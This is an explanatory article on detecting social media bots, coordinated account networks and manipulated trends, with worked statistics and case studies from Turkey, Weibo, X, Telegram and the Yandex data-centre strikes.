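All three sizes are measured after compression. "Joined" is the size of the two segments put together, and "smaller" and "larger" are the sizes of the two segments separately. Suppose each segment compresses to 100 bytes. If they follow the same pattern, the joined text might compress to 110 bytes, for a distance of 0.1. If they have little in common, it might need 190 bytes, for a distance of 0.9. The software sorts an account's distances into ten ranges for actions and ten for content. These 20 numbers are the only features, and the classifier labels an account according to the most similar accounts in the training data.

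On 32,056 bots and 42,773 humans from public datasets, the method reached an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for version 4 of Botometer. That is impressive because the method used 20 features and Botometer used more than 1,000. But neither score is a reliable guide to performance on new bots, because the data came from the same collection that Hays and colleagues had criticised, and Botometer's developers had trained it on much of the same material.

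The method did better on accounts that Twitter had linked to influence campaigns. Its F1 averaged 0.88 across 32 campaigns and ranged from 0.71 to 1.00. The best of three existing methods for finding coordinated accounts averaged 0.76. On the fox8 botnet, the method scored 0.94, but two of the existing methods scored 0.99.

Ariyarathne and colleagues tested one account at a time and trained the classifier on all the others, including the rest of the same campaign. They also reported the settings that worked best. The results therefore show that the method can find more members of a campaign once investigators have identified some of them, but not that it can discover a new campaign.

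### Hijacked accounts and human-run sockpuppets

A bot score measures how closely an account resembles known automated accounts, not who controls it or why. Many of the accounts behind false trends are not automated in a way that the features used for scoring would capture.

In Turkey, sellers added only one short-lived post per attack to a hijacked account that its owner was still using normally. Botometer analyzed an account's 200 most recent posts, so a check an hour later would have found only the owner's posts. Even during the attack, the false post would have been one of up to 200, too few to change most of the features Botometer used. This is inferred from how the detector works, and measuring how often it fails would require a test on known hijacked accounts.

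Measuring changes in behaviour could help while the attacker's posts are still online, because it can detect a sudden switch from family news to betting slogans. Once the posts are gone, it would help only if somebody had recorded them in time. The platform can detect such attacks much more easily because it can also see logins from unfamiliar devices.

A low bot score is correct for sockpuppets that people run by hand, because they involve little or no automation. Posting rates revealed few of the Chinese water army workers or the South Korean agents. Ariyarathne and colleagues also found that the accounts in some influence campaigns behaved much like ordinary ones, and note that campaigns employing real people are especially hard to detect.

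Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because a detector that flagged the agents' accounts for ordinary human behaviour would also flag millions of other people. The agents' emails and the identical posts on different accounts exposed them, but this evidence would not show up in the features of a single account.

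## Detecting coordinated groups and false trends

An account that posts a slogan once draws no suspicion unless, say, 200 others posted the same slogan in the same minute. To find campaigns like the South Korean one, researchers therefore compare accounts and test whether several act alike more often than independent users would, rather than judging whether each one is a bot. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) gave this approach a general form that much later work follows.

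### Building a network of similar accounts

The method needs no labelled examples:

1. Choose a trace, meaning a kind of behaviour that independent users would rarely share. It could be reposting the same messages, using the same hashtags in the same order, posting the same images or posting at the same times.
2. Discard accounts with too little activity to compare.
3. Link each account to the traces it left, for example to every message it reposted.
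4. Give common traces less weight, because many unconnected people share a viral joke.
5. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
6. Keep only the strongest links between accounts and read off the groups. Two accounts belong to the same group if a chain of links connects them.

A common choice for step 5 is cosine similarity. Without the weighting in step 4, and if no account reposts a message twice, it is

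$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{messages both accounts reposted}}{\sqrt{a \times b}}$$

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of messages that each account reposted. Two accounts with 10 reposts each and 9 in common have a similarity of 9/10, or 0.9. A pair with only one in common has 0.1.

Weighting can reverse that order. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) weights each trace by ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is how many of them left the trace. Among 10,000 accounts, a popular message that 5,000 reposted has a weight of 1.1, and an obscure one that 10 reposted has a weight of 6.9. If the first pair's nine shared messages are all popular and each account's tenth is obscure, the pair's similarity drops from 0.9 to 0.19. If the second pair's one shared message is obscure and the rest are popular, their similarity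 rises from 0.1 to 0.81. Researchers usually want this effect, but it also means that a single obscure message can make two accounts look nearly identical.

In one of their five case studies, Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order on the same day around the 2018 US midterm elections. Each account had to have at least five original posts and five different hashtags that day. They found 617 daily cases of coordination involving 1,809 accounts. The largest group on 22 October had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent President Trump a message when someone died from gun violence. The app varied its wording, so a search for identical text could have missed it. The accounts were coordinated, but their owners had presumably installed the app because they wanted stricter gun control.

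Another case study covered 11,669 accounts that posted about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation that disinformation campaigns targeted during Syria's civil war. The researchers compared accounts with at least ten reposts, weighted the messages and kept the strongest 0.5% of links between accounts. They found one group that reposted attacks on the White Helmets and another that reposted messages in support. When they checked the results by hand, nearly all the accounts seemed coordinated. The check was partly circular, however, because they considered it suspicious in this context for accounts to have many reposts in common.

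Pacheco and colleagues could calculate bot scores in three of the case studies. Coordinated accounts were more likely than others to have high scores, but in two of the three studies most of them scored as human, so a bot detector would have missed them.

### Similarity without a plan

Accounts can behave alike for innocent reasons. Pacheco and colleagues mention share buttons on news websites, which produce identical posts, and activists who use a common hashtag to draw attention to their cause. Fans do the same, and breaking news makes thousands of strangers post about the same subject within minutes.

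The usual defence is to keep only the strongest links, but researchers choose the threshold by hand. Pacheco and colleagues kept 1% of links in one case study and 0.5% in two others. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) kept one link in 100,000 and then examined the resulting groups manually. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a survey of the field, describes such thresholds as arbitrary and as the most common approach. A fixed percentage also leaves some links in place even if nobody is coordinating.

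A better test compares the similarity of each pair of accounts with what chance would produce. Silva and colleagues use a null model in which accounts act independently. They shuffle which accounts used which hashtags, but keep how often each account used hashtags and how popular each hashtag was. The p-value is the share of shuffled versions in which the pair is at least as similar as in the real data.

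A fixed similarity threshold would treat two pairs of accounts in data on a Cuban operation the same, because each pair had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. But chance would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. Two accounts that have each used hashtags 500 times typically reach a similarity above 0.9 by chance alone, compared with about 0.2 for two that have each used them ten times.

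Silva and colleagues ranked accounts by suspicion, using the combined p-values for reposts, hashtags and links. They tested the ranking on accounts from nine operations that a platform had identified, mixed with control accounts that had posted about related topics. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen operation account ranks above a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

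The best version averaged about 0.75, but results ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where the control accounts looked more coordinated than the real campaign. The test also covered only about half of the operations' 9,822 accounts, because the others left too few traces.

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, examined the timing of posts and found that whether coordination can be detected depends on the null model, which defines the timing expected by chance. One null model redraws an account's posting times from its own usual hours, so that two people who are both online at lunchtime do not look coordinated. Another redraws them from the times when everyone posted about the same item, which allows for many accounts reacting to breaking news at once. Across 26 operations, switching between null models changed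 whether most kinds of coordination should be detectable.

They also worked out how strong the evidence must be to find a group. Each pair of accounts receives a score of −ln(*p*) − 1, which averages zero if the accounts are independent. A search through every possible group of *k* accounts among *n* will succeed, in large populations, if the average score within the coordinated group exceeds

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/k)}{k-1}}$$

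Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 100 needs an average score of about 0.43 to be detected, while a group of ten needs 1.75. Practical methods require a higher score when searching every possible group would take too long. Combining independent kinds of evidence lowers the required score, and four equally strong kinds halve it.

A tightly connected group of accounts is, by itself, weak evidence of coordination. Iannucci and colleagues found that their search methods nearly always returned a statistically significant group, even when it did not match the known operation. They also cite work by Pantè and colleagues in which evidence of coordination between different states' campaigns disappeared once ordinary accounts were added for comparison.

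No null model would prevent a detector from flagging fans or party volunteers who post at an agreed time, because they really are coordinating, whether or not that counts as manipulation.

Researchers also have few reliable examples for testing detection methods. Platforms' lists of removed accounts include only the accounts they caught, and Silva and colleagues note that the lists do not show which accounts worked together. Court records like those from South Korea are rare.

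### Starting from known paid reposters

Researchers who already know some paid accounts can look for others connected to them. In *Analysis of and Defense against Crowd-Retweeting based Spam in Social Networks*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2018) obtained a list of paid Weibo accounts from the job sites Zhubajie and Sandaha. By 2012 they had identified 11,045 workers and 3,658 customers.

Follower links connected these accounts about 60 times more densely than random samples of users. Workers followed customers to repost their messages and followed each other, probably to find more jobs. Customers otherwise behaved much like normal users, so Liu and colleagues wrote a separate algorithm for each role.

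The algorithm for workers starts with a set of known workers, called seeds, and passes suspicion to the accounts that follow them:

$$s_i = 0.85 \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j + 0.15\, d_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the suspicion score of account *i*, and the sum covers every account *j* that it follows. The weight $w_{ij}$ is larger if the two accounts repost the same sources about equally often. The starting score $d_i$ is split equally among the seeds and is zero for every other account. The algorithm repeats the calculation until the scores settle. It then combines each account's score with how similar its repost sources are, on average, to those of the seeds. This helps to find workers who follow few other workers.

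The algorithm for detecting customers uses the reposts themselves. An account gets a higher customer score if many likely workers follow it and repost it directly, and a higher worker score if it reposts many likely customers. The algorithm updates both scores over repeated rounds, using each to refine the other.

| Role | Accounts to find | Found | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
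| Workers | 63 | 43 | 4 | 0.915 | 0.683 |
| Customers | 237 | 210 | 30 | 0.875 | 0.886 |

The numbers of accounts found and wrongly flagged can be calculated from the precision and recall given in the paper. These numbers are small because the test set had only 1,607 accounts, including 50 seeds. Most of the others were accounts that the seeds followed, so customers made up about 15% of the set, far more than on Weibo as a whole. Liu and colleagues also chose the threshold for workers that gave the best result on the test. The scores therefore probably overstate how well the algorithms would work on all of Weibo.

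The approach needs good seeds, but today's web shops do not publish which accounts delivered an order. A researcher can still get seeds by placing orders and tracing the accounts that deliver them, as NATO StratCom COE did.

### Classifying the trend itself

Another option is to judge the topic as a whole rather than the individual accounts. In Turkey, two questions about deleted posts were enough to do this, but most false trends don't leave such obvious evidence. Ferrara, Varol and colleagues tried to separate promoted hashtags from organic ones in *Detection of Promoted Social Media Campaigns* (2016). *Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) describes the work in full.

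Researchers used advertising as a stand-in for hidden manipulation. Twitter sold one place a day on its US trending list and labelled it as promoted, so the researchers had reliable examples without guessing who was behind a hashtag. They collected 75 promoted hashtags from early 2013 and 852 organic ones from the first half of March 2013, then hid the labels from the classifier.

Organic and promoted trends could both rise suddenly or gradually, so the shape of a hashtag's growth did not distinguish them. But replies made up 20% of the posts for the average organic trend and 7.5% for the average promoted one, while reposts made up 33% for organic trends and 42% for promoted ones.

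The researchers calculated 487 features in five classes:

- **Network:** who reposted or mentioned whom, and which hashtags appeared together.
- **Users:** followers, past posts and similar facts about the accounts.
- **Timing:** the number of posts and the gaps between them.
- **Content:** the length of posts, the parts of speech and the number of links.
- **Sentiment:** the emotional tone of the words and emoticons.

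Each feature was measured over six-hour windows that moved forward 20 minutes at a time, producing a set of curves for every trend. To classify a new trend, the software finds the five labelled trends with the most similar curve for each feature. It stretches or compresses time so that a slow campaign can match a fast one. The trend's score is the average share of promoted hashtags among these matches.

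The classifier's AUC was about 0.75 when a hashtag began to trend and later rose above 0.95. Only about 15% of the posts about a promoted hashtag appeared before it trended, so the classifier had little data at first. User features helped most early on. Network and timing features became more useful once more people had joined in, and content features helped throughout.

The later result is less useful against false trends than it looks. Varol and colleagues appear to measure delays in 20-minute steps. If so, their best accuracy came almost seven hours after a hashtag began to trend, when the typical attacked keyword in Turkey would already have left the list. The 0.95 score may also be too high, because they seem to have picked the best of 487 features using the same small set of trends they report results on.

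Advertised trends are also an imperfect stand-in for manipulated ones. An advertiser bought a visible place on the list and real users responded, whereas a manipulator needs false activity to reach the list. Some of the errors suggest that the classifier learned something about promotion in general. It flagged #madmen and #watchsuitstonight, which were labeled organic in the data but had been advertised on television or radio. These were still not false trends, because real audiences were responding to the advertisements.

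### When every post has different wording

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how well detectors work when a language model words every post differently. They used Telegram, where channels broadcast messages to subscribers, and collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. They then added invented campaigns to copies of this data, so they knew which channels belonged to each one. They did not publish any of the invented messages on Telegram.

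A campaign had between five and 20 channels. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four that promoted a fictional claim. A language model wrote all of them. The researchers varied the wording, timing and links to see which detectors would fail:

| Signal | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Paraphrased posts | 0.36–0.53 |
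| Timing | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared links | Posts contain the same link | 1.00 | No link | Near chance |
| Similar wording | Paraphrases that repeat invented names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

The last detector converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for posts from different channels with nearly the same numbers. It worked even when half of a campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

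The quiet campaigns were hard to pick out, despite AUCs of 0.87 and 0.94, because there were only ten campaign channels among nearly 200 real ones. On average, at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. To find eight of the ten campaign channels in the hardest case, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels. It wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that collect open-source intelligence, many of which relay the same reports, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones.

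Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation of Telegram in which a language model played 100 of the channels. Every detector failed there, because the simulated channels were about 40 times more similar to each other than the real ones. This is a good reason to distrust tests of detectors on simulated users. Such similarity could also become a problem on real platforms if ordinary people increasingly let language models write their posts.

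Someone who wants to fake a trend has less freedom than the operators of these campaigns, because the posts must share a keyword and appear in a sudden burst. A single burst may be breaking news, but a group of accounts that keeps joining unrelated bursts within the same few minutes is much harder to explain innocently. Finding this pattern requires saved posts, and an operator can avoid creating it by using new accounts each time.

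The software used to post is another clue to coordination, and rewording the posts does not remove it. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) compares the apps that accounts post from. Many unconnected people use the same popular apps, so the method checks each similarity against shuffled data before counting it as evidence.

### Repeated text in Japanese-language X

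Many operators still do not reword their posts. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied all the posts that X had classified as Japanese from May 2024 to March 2026. They found that 1,065,150 of the accounts behind these posts wrote mainly in Chinese, which they recognised by the lack of kana, the syllabic characters used in Japanese.

They first removed emoji, links, user names and spaces from the posts. The most common cleaned text, roughly "an opportunity to make money", appeared in 65.6 million posts, only 2,327 of which were identical before the cleaning.

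They classed a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times. They classed an account as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts. By these criteria, 734,173 of the Chinese-language accounts (69%) were coordinated. Half of these coordinated accounts were active for less than two days.

X had suspended 96.8% of these accounts by the time the researchers checked, compared with 22% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. This supports the classification, although X does not publish its reasons for suspending accounts and may have been looking for the same repetition. The rule does not test whether accounts posted the same text by chance. "Good morning" would easily qualify as a coordinated text, and in a one-month comparison, 10.7% of Japanese-language accounts met the criterion, compared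 with 63.0% of Chinese-language accounts. The gap is convincing, but some of the flagged accounts may belong to people who mostly post stock phrases.

Political claims made up only 0.038% of the coordinated accounts' posts. Offers of money accounted for 23%, and much of the rest was praise, small talk or fragments with no clear message. A surge in November 2024 began two days after a driver killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai. Only three of the accounts' 207,534 text posts during the surge contained words about the attack, which suggests that the surge was not an attempt to drown out discussion of it.

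The surge also came five days after X began to pay creators for engagement from paying users, and 2.4% of the posts mentioned the payment scheme, seven times the share among other Chinese-language accounts. Money is therefore the more likely motive. Ichikawa and colleagues call the finding tentative because activity by the other Chinese-language accounts rose about sevenfold that day, possibly due to a change in how X classified posts.

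The researchers also examined 116,532 posts by coordinated accounts that had each received at least 1,000 replies, reposts or other reactions. Most of the reactions came from other coordinated accounts. Posts that a language model had labelled as illegal material were an exception, as they drew 40.7% of their reactions from outside the Chinese-language accounts. However, human checkers reclassified most of a sample of these posts as ordinary sexual solicitation.

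## How false accounts distort studies that count posts

Many studies of politics, health and financial markets count posts on several topics and treat the counts as a measure of public attention. This is similar to the mistake of treating 65.6 million posts offering "an opportunity to make money" as a sign of what people on X were interested in.

Suppose a researcher wants to know *A*, the number of posts that users would have made about a topic if nobody had manipulated it. The number the researcher actually collects is

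$$N = A + F + I - D$$

Here *F* is the number of false posts, and *I* is the number of posts by real users who joined in because the false activity drew their attention. *D* is the number of posts, false or genuine, that disappeared before the researcher collected the data.

*N* would still rank topics correctly if it were 20% higher than *A* for every topic. But manipulators promote particular topics, so the error differs from one topic to the next and the ranking can be wrong.

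### Unequal inflation

Suppose a study counts 10,000 posts about a tax reform and 8,000 about a hospital strike. If false accounts wrote 40% of the posts about the reform and 5% of those about the strike, the genuine totals are 6,000 and 7,600, and the strike is the bigger topic. With the strike's share at 5%, the reform loses its lead once false accounts write more than 24% of its posts.

With the same numbers, false posts can also make a declining topic appear to grow. If a topic had 8,000 posts one week, 5% of them false, and 10,000 the next, 40% of them false, an apparent rise of 25% would really be a fall of 21%. Knowing the platform's average share of false posts would not correct either error, because subtracting the same percentage from both totals still leaves the tax reform ahead and the topic rising.

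False posts distort studies of broad topics less than studies of narrow ones. The South Korean agents wrote about 2% of the original political posts in Keller and colleagues' sample, too few to change a count of all political posts very much. But a new hashtag may consist almost entirely of false posts. Because trending algorithms tend to favour new terms, researchers who choose their case studies from a trending list are more likely to pick a manipulated topic. In Turkey in the summer of 2019, a researcher choosing from the day's top five trends would have had an almost even chance of picking a manipulated one.

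### The anti-Syrian hashtag

On 3 September 2018, Turkish sellers pushed #SuriyelilerDefolsun ("Syrians get out") onto the trending list with posts that they quickly deleted. Real users noticed it there, and it caused widespread controversy. The media discussed it at length, and it received 265 entries on Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish site where people write about current terms.

*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* reports that several academic works later attributed the hashtag to the public, and that two of them used it as a case study. A doctoral dissertation said that social media users had launched it because they feared a new wave of mass migration.

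A search for the hashtag after the event would not have revealed the mistake, because deletion had removed most or all of the sellers' posts. The count of posts by real users may therefore have been about right, but the explanation of how the hashtag began was wrong. The remaining posts are still evidence of how people reacted. Their number does not show how many people agreed with the slogan, because people who object to a slogan often repeat it.

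Checking post counts against news coverage may not reveal this kind of error either. In 2019 pro-government groups organised #ÇünküÇaldılar ("Because they stole"), which accused the opposition of stealing votes in Istanbul, and pushed it onto the trending list. Binali Yıldırım, the ruling party's candidate for mayor, joined in. The mainstream media presented the slogan as a grassroots campaign, and it received 352 entries on Ekşi Sözlük, where users said they were writing about it because the public was discussing it. Yıldırım later called the campaign "an operation to create a perception". The news coverage, the Ekşi Sözlük entries and the post counts all followed from the same false trend, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

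### Why removing false posts is not enough

Removing every false post can still leave a count too high, because false posts can prompt real ones. Suppose 1,000 people would each have posted once about a topic without any manipulation. A manipulator adds 400 false posts, which put the topic on the trending list, and 300 more people see it there and post once each. A perfect detector would remove the 400 false posts from the total of 1,700 and leave 1,300, which is 30% more than there would have been without the manipulation. The detector would be right to keep the extra 300 posts, because real people wrote them, but they show how people respond to a trending topic, not what they would have discussed otherwise.

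The figure of 300 is invented. In Turkey, appearing on the trending list initially brought in only about one extra post a minute. But the effect varied widely between hashtags depending on their topic, as three examples from *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* show.

Only the sellers' accounts used #SamsununAdresiMacellanCafe, an advertisement for a café, so removing the false posts correctly shows no public interest. At the other extreme, the anti-Syrian hashtag drew a large public response that might not have happened that day, or at all, without the attack.

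The third example, #İstanbulunUmuduİmamoğlu, praised Ekrem İmamoğlu, the opposition's candidate for mayor of Istanbul. Sellers attacked it at 17:11, and popular users then adopted it and received many reposts. Some of these supporters would probably have praised İmamoğlu that day in other words. A study of support for the candidate might therefore be only slightly wrong, but a study of this slogan could be badly wrong. Researchers need to decide whether they are measuring support for the candidate or use of the slogan before they correct the count.

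False trends can also lower the counts of topics that nobody manipulated. A trending list has limited places, so a false trend pushes another topic down or off the list. That topic then gets fewer posts than it would have in its original place. Bot detectors can't correct this undercount, because the missing posts were never written.

One partial solution is to count posts made before a topic reached the list separately from those made after. The earlier count contains fewer induced posts, but it also misses people who would have joined the conversation later anyway.

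### Twitter's own counts

A platform's own figures might seem more reliable, since the company can see every post and has better information about false accounts. Twitter used to supply a "volume" for many trends, meaning the number of posts about the topic. But these volumes did not match the posts that the EPFL researchers found:

| Median for each trend | Attacked trends | Other trends |
|---|---|---|
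| Volume reported by Twitter | 18,000 | 27,000 |
| Undeleted posts in the 1% sample | 166 | 64 |
| The same posts, scaled up to the whole platform | 16,600 | 6,400 |

Attacked trends had more posts in the sample than other trends but a lower reported volume. The researchers suggest that Twitter may have left out posts by bot-like accounts when it calculated the volume. If so, Twitter could recognise some of the false activity but still let the keywords trend.

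Missing data could also explain why attacked trends had a lower median volume. The lowest volume in the data was 10,000, probably because Twitter gave no figure for smaller trends. The median volumes would then cover only larger trends. Suppose five ordinary trends had 4,000, 6,000, 8,000, 20,000 and 34,000 posts. Their median is 8,000, but Twitter would report a volume only for the last two, which have a median of 27,000. Five attacked trends with 12,000, 15,000, 18,000, 22,000 and 30,000 posts would all have a reported volume, with a median of 18,000. The attacked trends would have a lower median reported volume even though the typical attacked trend was larger and Twitter had filtered nothing.

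This explanation is plausible because the typical trend in the "other" group had only about 6,400 posts, as estimated from the sample, which is well below the cut-off. The paper does not state whether both medians cover the same trends. If they do, the cut-off cannot explain the difference, and the researchers' explanation becomes much more likely.

Researchers should not combine the volumes Twitter reports with counts from a sample as if they measured the same thing. Platforms can also change what they display. Weibo, for example, stopped showing exact repost totals above 1 million, so researchers cannot use its public counters to rank the most reposted messages.

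### Results with and without bots

Researchers can test how much false accounts affect a result by repeating the analysis without them. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) did this in *The spread of true and false news online*, a study of about 126,000 rumour cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. Fact-checking organisations had already judged whether the rumours were true. The study found that false news spread farther and faster than true news.

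For "The Spread of True and False News Online," a 2018 study of Twitter, researchers used a bot detector to remove suspected bots, then put them back and repeated the analysis. Their main conclusions did not change. The conclusions also held when they used a different detector, and when they removed every cascade that a bot had started, including the reposts by humans. Bots accelerated the spread of true and false news by roughly the same amount.

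The result held up when bots were removed because the study compared two kinds of news, and an error that affects both about equally has little effect on the comparison. An estimate of how many people had shared false news would have been less robust. Removing whole cascades was a particularly useful test because it also removed some of the posts that bots had induced. However, both detectors looked for automated accounts, so the tests do not rule out an effect from sockpuppets that people ran by hand.

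Bots made more difference in *E-Cigarette Surveillance With Social Media Data* (Allem, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017). The study covered about 6.2 million posts about e-cigarettes from December 2016 to April 2017 and used machine learning to separate social bots from people. People's hashtags were mainly about vaping as a habit, an identity and a community, while bots were significantly more likely to use hashtags about new products and quitting smoking. Counting the two groups together would have overstated how much the public associated e-cigarettes with quitting.

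The problem also affects finance, where some analysts use the number of posts about a stock to predict its price or trading volume. *Cashtag Piggybacking* (Cresci, Lillo and colleagues, 2019) examined 9 million posts about stocks on US markets. It found coordinated accounts that mentioned low-value stocks alongside well-known ones, probably to promote the cheaper stocks. A detector classified 71% of the accounts that wrote the suspicious posts as bots. The study did not recalculate a price forecast without them, but a forecast based on post counts would have included the campaign's posts as if they showed interest from investors.

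On Weibo, removing suspected spam accounts changed a conclusion about how topics grow, since reposts followed the expected log-normal pattern only afterwards.

False accounts distort comparisons between topics or groups most when their posts are concentrated in one of them. Researchers should report the estimated share of posts from false accounts separately for each topic or group, because a low overall share can hide a large difference between them.

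### Better ways to count

Counting distinct accounts instead of posts stops a few very active accounts from dominating the total. It would do little to correct the totals for the Turkish attacks, in which each account posted a keyword only once. It also does not give the number of people, since one person can control many accounts, as the fans who used the Xingyuan app did.

Saving posts as they appear captures those that accounts later delete. The EPFL researchers' data shows that the time of collection can matter a lot, especially for posts with a location attached. Attacked trends accounted for 77.6% of these located posts. The accounts later deleted 95% of the located posts about attacked trends, compared with 14% of those about other trends. By these figures, attacked trends would have made up only about 17% of the located posts in data collected after the deletions.

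Neither percentage is a good measure of public attention, because the live collection includes the false posts and the later one lacks evidence of the manipulation. Researchers need both the posts and the deletion notices to recognise the burst and remove it from the count. Keeping deleted posts creates a privacy problem, but storing only the times, keywords and anonymous account codes would preserve much of the evidence.

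A live sample also has to be large enough to compare topics. A 1% sample would contain about 100 of the 10,000 posts on the tax reform and 80 of the 8,000 on the strike. Even with no false posts, chance would put the smaller topic ahead in about 7% of samples. For topics with a few hundred posts, the order would be much less reliable.

Researchers who use a bot detector should also repeat the count at several thresholds. In this invented example, the detector flags different shares of the posts as its threshold changes:

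| Threshold | Tax reform: posts flagged | Posts left | Hospital strike: posts flagged | Posts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 4,500 | 20% | 6,400 |
| Medium | 40% | 6,000 | 5% | 7,600 |
| High | 20% | 8,000 | 2% | 7,840 |

The strike is the larger topic at the first two thresholds, and the tax reform is slightly larger at the third. Reporting only one threshold would make the order look more certain than it is. Even if the order stayed the same at every threshold, it could still be wrong, because a detector can miss the same false accounts at all of them.

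### Correcting the share of flagged accounts

Researchers can correct the share of accounts that a detector flags if they know its recall and its specificity, which is the share of genuine accounts that it leaves alone. If *p* is the true share of false accounts, then

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{recall} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)$$

The first term is the false accounts that the detector catches, and the second is the genuine accounts that it flags by mistake. Solving for *p* gives

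$$p = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a detector with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 15% of accounts. The estimated share of false accounts is (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 13.3%. Among 1,000 accounts, about 133 would be false, and the detector would flag 107 of them and 43 genuine accounts, 150 in total.

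The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. With other error rates, the same 15% can mean something very different:

| Recall | Specificity | Estimated share of false accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 17.7% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 13.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 7.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 22.2% |

Specificity matters most when false accounts are rare, and measuring it precisely takes a lot of work. If a detector left alone 95% of a sample of 500 genuine accounts, the usual margin of error on its specificity would be about two percentage points either way. That uncertainty by itself would mean the 13.3% estimate could be anywhere from about 11% to 15.5%.

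The error rates must also come from accounts like those in the study, not from a benchmark dataset. The formula gives a negative result whenever a detector flags a smaller share of accounts than its assumed false-alarm rate. Such a result suggests that the rates do not fit or that the sample is too small. The correction estimates only how many accounts are false, so researchers cannot use it to decide which ones to remove.

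A further step is necessary to get from accounts to posts. If false accounts post *k* times as often as genuine ones, their share of posts is

$$\text{share of posts} = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

If 13.3% of accounts are false and each posts five times as often as a genuine account, they produce 43% of the posts. If each posts a fifth as often, they produce 3%. Researchers therefore need to know how active the false accounts are on the topic being studied, as well as how many there are on the platform.

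### Bot shares in the headlines

The difference between accounts and posts is easy to miss in press reports. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) describes a study by the detection company Cyabra of posts about Georgia's 2026 election for governor. Cyabra concluded that inauthentic accounts posted as many as one in four replies on X during some periods, including the week of a debate.

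The false accounts could have written a quarter of the replies while making up a much smaller share of the accounts. If 300 false accounts each wrote 50 replies and 15,000 genuine users each wrote three, the false accounts would have produced a quarter of the replies but made up only about 2% of the accounts. "As many as" also means the figure is for the worst periods, so the average over the campaign could have been much lower.

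Cyabra said that hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another and joining the same conversations. These signs justify investigation, but many genuine users also reply to the same posts at the same time during a debate. The company did not establish who ran the accounts, whether they were in the United States or why they attacked both candidates.

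Without the detector's error rates, nobody can correct the figure of one in four. If its specificity for replies were 0.95 and its recall 0.80, the true share would be about 27%. With a specificity of 0.85 and the same recall, it would be about 15%. The figure also depends on which conversations were sampled. A Cyabra executive told WSB-TV that the accounts look for inflammatory conversations to amplify, so a sample that concentrated on heated arguments would contain a higher proportion of these accounts than the election discussion as a whole.

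Such reports can still be useful as warnings, especially if they name accounts that others can check. To serve as measurements, they would need to state what the percentage is a share of, how the company chose the posts and how often its system is wrong.

### Did strikes on Yandex silence Russian bots?

In October 2026, people drew conclusions about bots from a chart that did not measure social media posts. Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex on 8, 9 and 11 October. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the next day that there was less hate on social media because there were fewer bots, according to *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* (Allnutt, 2026). Others claimed that accounts supporting the German party AfD or Donald Trump had gone quiet.

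The main evidence was a chart from Cloudflare, a company that helps websites handle and block automated traffic. It showed a collapse in bot traffic from Yandex's network. But *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* (Holnburger, 2026) explains that Cloudflare was counting visits to websites by automated programs whose operators it had verified. Most of Yandex's programs were probably crawlers, which collect pages for its search engine. A social bot that pretends to be a person on X would not appear in that count.

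The chart also covered only Yandex's own network. Reuter (2026) points out in *Aus brennenden Rechenzentren in Russland wird kein Bot-Ausfall bei der AfD* that Cloudflare's figures for Russia as a whole showed no clear drop in bot traffic. Several news outlets had repeated or supported the claim anyway. DiResta (2026) notes in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that much of the apparent confirmation came from people's impressions that social media had become more pleasant.

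Studies of posts gave mixed results. The monitoring company LetsData found that the Russia-linked networks it tracks had kept their usual weekly rhythm (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). One network had switched to promoting a fake version of the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform.

Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, reported by contrast that activity by suspicious accounts on Facebook and Telegram fell sharply after the strikes, according to Texty's *На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу* (2026). A month later, the Ukrainian group CAT-UA reported that pro-Kremlin messages had decreased on three of the five topics it tracked on 8 and 11 October. *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026) describes this as indirect signs of a partial dip.

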